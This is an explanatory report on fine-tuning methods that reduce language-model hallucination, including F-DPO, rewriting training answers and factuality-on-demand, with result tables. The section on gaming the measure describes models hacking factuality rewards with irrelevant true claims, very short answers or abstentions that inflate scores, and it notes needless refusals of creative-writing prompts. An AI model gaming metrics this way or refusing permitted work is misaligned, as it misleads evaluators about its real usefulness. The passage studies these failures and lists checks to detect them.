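Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO gave a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven, but Gemma 2 2B still hallucinated more after F-DPO than before training.

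The improvements are much less clear on AlpacaEval, a separate set of general instructions, where F-DPO lowered the hallucination rate in four models and raised it in three. Qwen3 8B, which had improved most on the researchers' own test, went from 1.7% to 3.0%. It was also the only model that became less helpful on AlpacaEval. Its average helpfulness score fell from 8.21 to 8.00 out of 10, although it rose from 4.76 to 7.07 on the researchers' own test.

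GPT-4o-mini also labelled the training data, so the models may have learned to give answers that this judge scores highly. The judge doesn't seem to have scored factuality alone. It gave 1 out of 10 to an answer that went along with a request to break an agency's encryption, and 9 to one that declined, because the first was illegal and unethical. The best evidence for F-DPO comes from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that needs no judge because its answers are fixed. On its multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5 14B rose from 50.0% to 58.5% correct with F-DPO, but fell to 47.2% with ordinary DPO.

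### Training only on what the model knows

*Knowledge-aligned fine-tuning* changes the example answers so that they don't require facts the starting model lacks. Becker and colleagues developed two ways to do this. In *Evidence Rewrite*, the starting model writes its own answer and expands it, a program checks each claim against Wikipedia, and another model writes a new answer from the supported claims. *Recall Rewrite* starts from the human answer and removes every claim that the starting model can't recall consistently when questioned. If too little remains, the new answer is a refusal, as it was for 302 of 3,467 examples.

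They tested both methods on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. These are the results for 500 biographies:

| Training examples | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4% |

Recall Rewrite's FActScore is misleading because this version of the metric counts every refusal as fully supported. Without the refusals, the score would be about 52%. Part of the remaining gain arises because the people the model declined to write about were mostly those on whom the ordinary fine-tuned model hallucinated. It also made only half as many supported claims, so it might fail a coverage minimum. In a separate test of instruction following, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

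A further experiment tested whether the unknown facts cause the hallucinations. Becker and colleagues made three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, but with different shares of known claims in the other answers:

| Known claims in training | Refusals on biographies | Share of claims supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

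Removing half of the unknown claims hardly helped. The models trained on unknown claims also almost never refused, despite seeing the same 302 refusals. This suggests that a developer can't cure invention just by adding examples of abstention while the other examples still teach the model to guess. (The sets also differed somewhat in claims per answer, from 12.6 to 16.5.)

For a model that answers from documents, the equivalent is to edit the example answers to remove anything the document doesn't support. Becker and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing unfaithful examples made such answers more faithful. In the Leeds template, the developer would replace every figure missing from its source with "not stated". Self-distillation and layer freezing address a different problem by protecting facts the model already knows.

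### Asking for a level of factuality

In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the user choose how much certainty to trade for detail. A prompt might ask for a biography containing only information the model is 90% confident in. To create training examples, they had Mistral 7B write a biography and GPT-4 split it into facts. They removed facts one at a time, starting with those Mistral rated least likely to be true, until the share of supported facts reached the target. Repeating this for targets from 10% to 100% produced up to ten versions of each biography.

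The table shows how often biographies of 183 other people met three targets:

| Method | 80% target | 90% target | 100% target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No request | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Request in the prompt only | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Request after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Training taught the model to respond to the request, which prompting alone did not do. But even at the 100% target, more than three quarters of the biographies contained at least one unsupported fact. A user who asks for complete accuracy may not get it, so the company still has to test the model at each setting it plans to offer.

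Higher targets also produced less informative biographies. At the same level of factuality, the trained model gave more facts than the untrained one, but Gong and colleagues describe the gap as small. Their formal definition of informativeness counts all facts, right or wrong, so it doesn't show how much useful information the biographies contained. The study covers only biographies and one older model.

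### How a model can game the measure

An Answer C to the Leeds task could read, "The company makes sales. It had a plant in Leeds. It has a board." The source supports all three claims, so the ungrounded-claim rate is zero. F1@K with a target of three gives C a perfect 1, compared with 0.80 for B and 0.75 for A. But C reports none of the three wanted facts, so its coverage is zero.

Training can push a model towards answers like this. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe an early model that, when asked who Leon Wildes is, called him an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. To prevent this, they combined three rewards:

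$$\frac{S}{C+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu R$$

where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $C$ the total. $R$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations and averaged the results over six test sets:

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Wins against starting model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
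| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The second combination did best on both factual measures and worst in the comparisons, because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. A tester who looked only at the first two columns would have chosen it. The opposite problem occurs when a reward measures only how much of the wanted content an answer covers. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses this by also requiring each part of an answer to be necessary and correct.

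Amatya and colleagues found other ways a model can score well when they compared five factuality methods on Llama 3.1 8B. One model averaged 0.6 claims per biography, which gave it the highest share of supported claims but the lowest F1@K. Another method's published model abstained on most SimpleQA questions, which raised its score because the measure left out abstentions.

They also retrained the model from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* and found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. This is weak evidence of gaming, because the other models that wrote full biographies included such claims at least as often. None of the five methods substantially improved on the starting model, but the training runs were smaller than the original ones. The run for *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used only a tenth of the original steps.

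Several simple checks can expose these strategies:

| Strategy | Check |
| --- | --- |
| Very short answers | Claims per answer and coverage |
| Vague answers, such as "sales changed" | Share of wanted numbers, names and dates that the answer gives |
| Trivial or irrelevant facts | Rate before and after removing claims that don't answer the question |
| Repetition | Rate before and after removing duplicates |
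| Refusing difficult inputs | Share of answerable inputs that the model answers |
| Phrases that sound reliable | Score before and after adding an empty phrase |

The relevance check needs care because, in Amatya and colleagues' hand-checked sample, the model that filtered claims was right about 99% of those it kept but only 55% of those it removed. For the last check, *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) adds phrases such as one stating that the summary follows from the document. These additions should not change a sound measure's score.

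Training with a judge can also leave behind the ungrounded claims that the judge misses. Suppose 10% of a model's claims are ungrounded and the judge catches 80% of them. If training removes only the ones it catches, about 2% of the claims are still ungrounded, but the judge now catches none of them. Correcting the flagged rate with the old sensitivity of 80% would give an estimate of zero. After any training that uses a judge, people therefore have to label a new sample of the model's claims, including ones that the judge passed.
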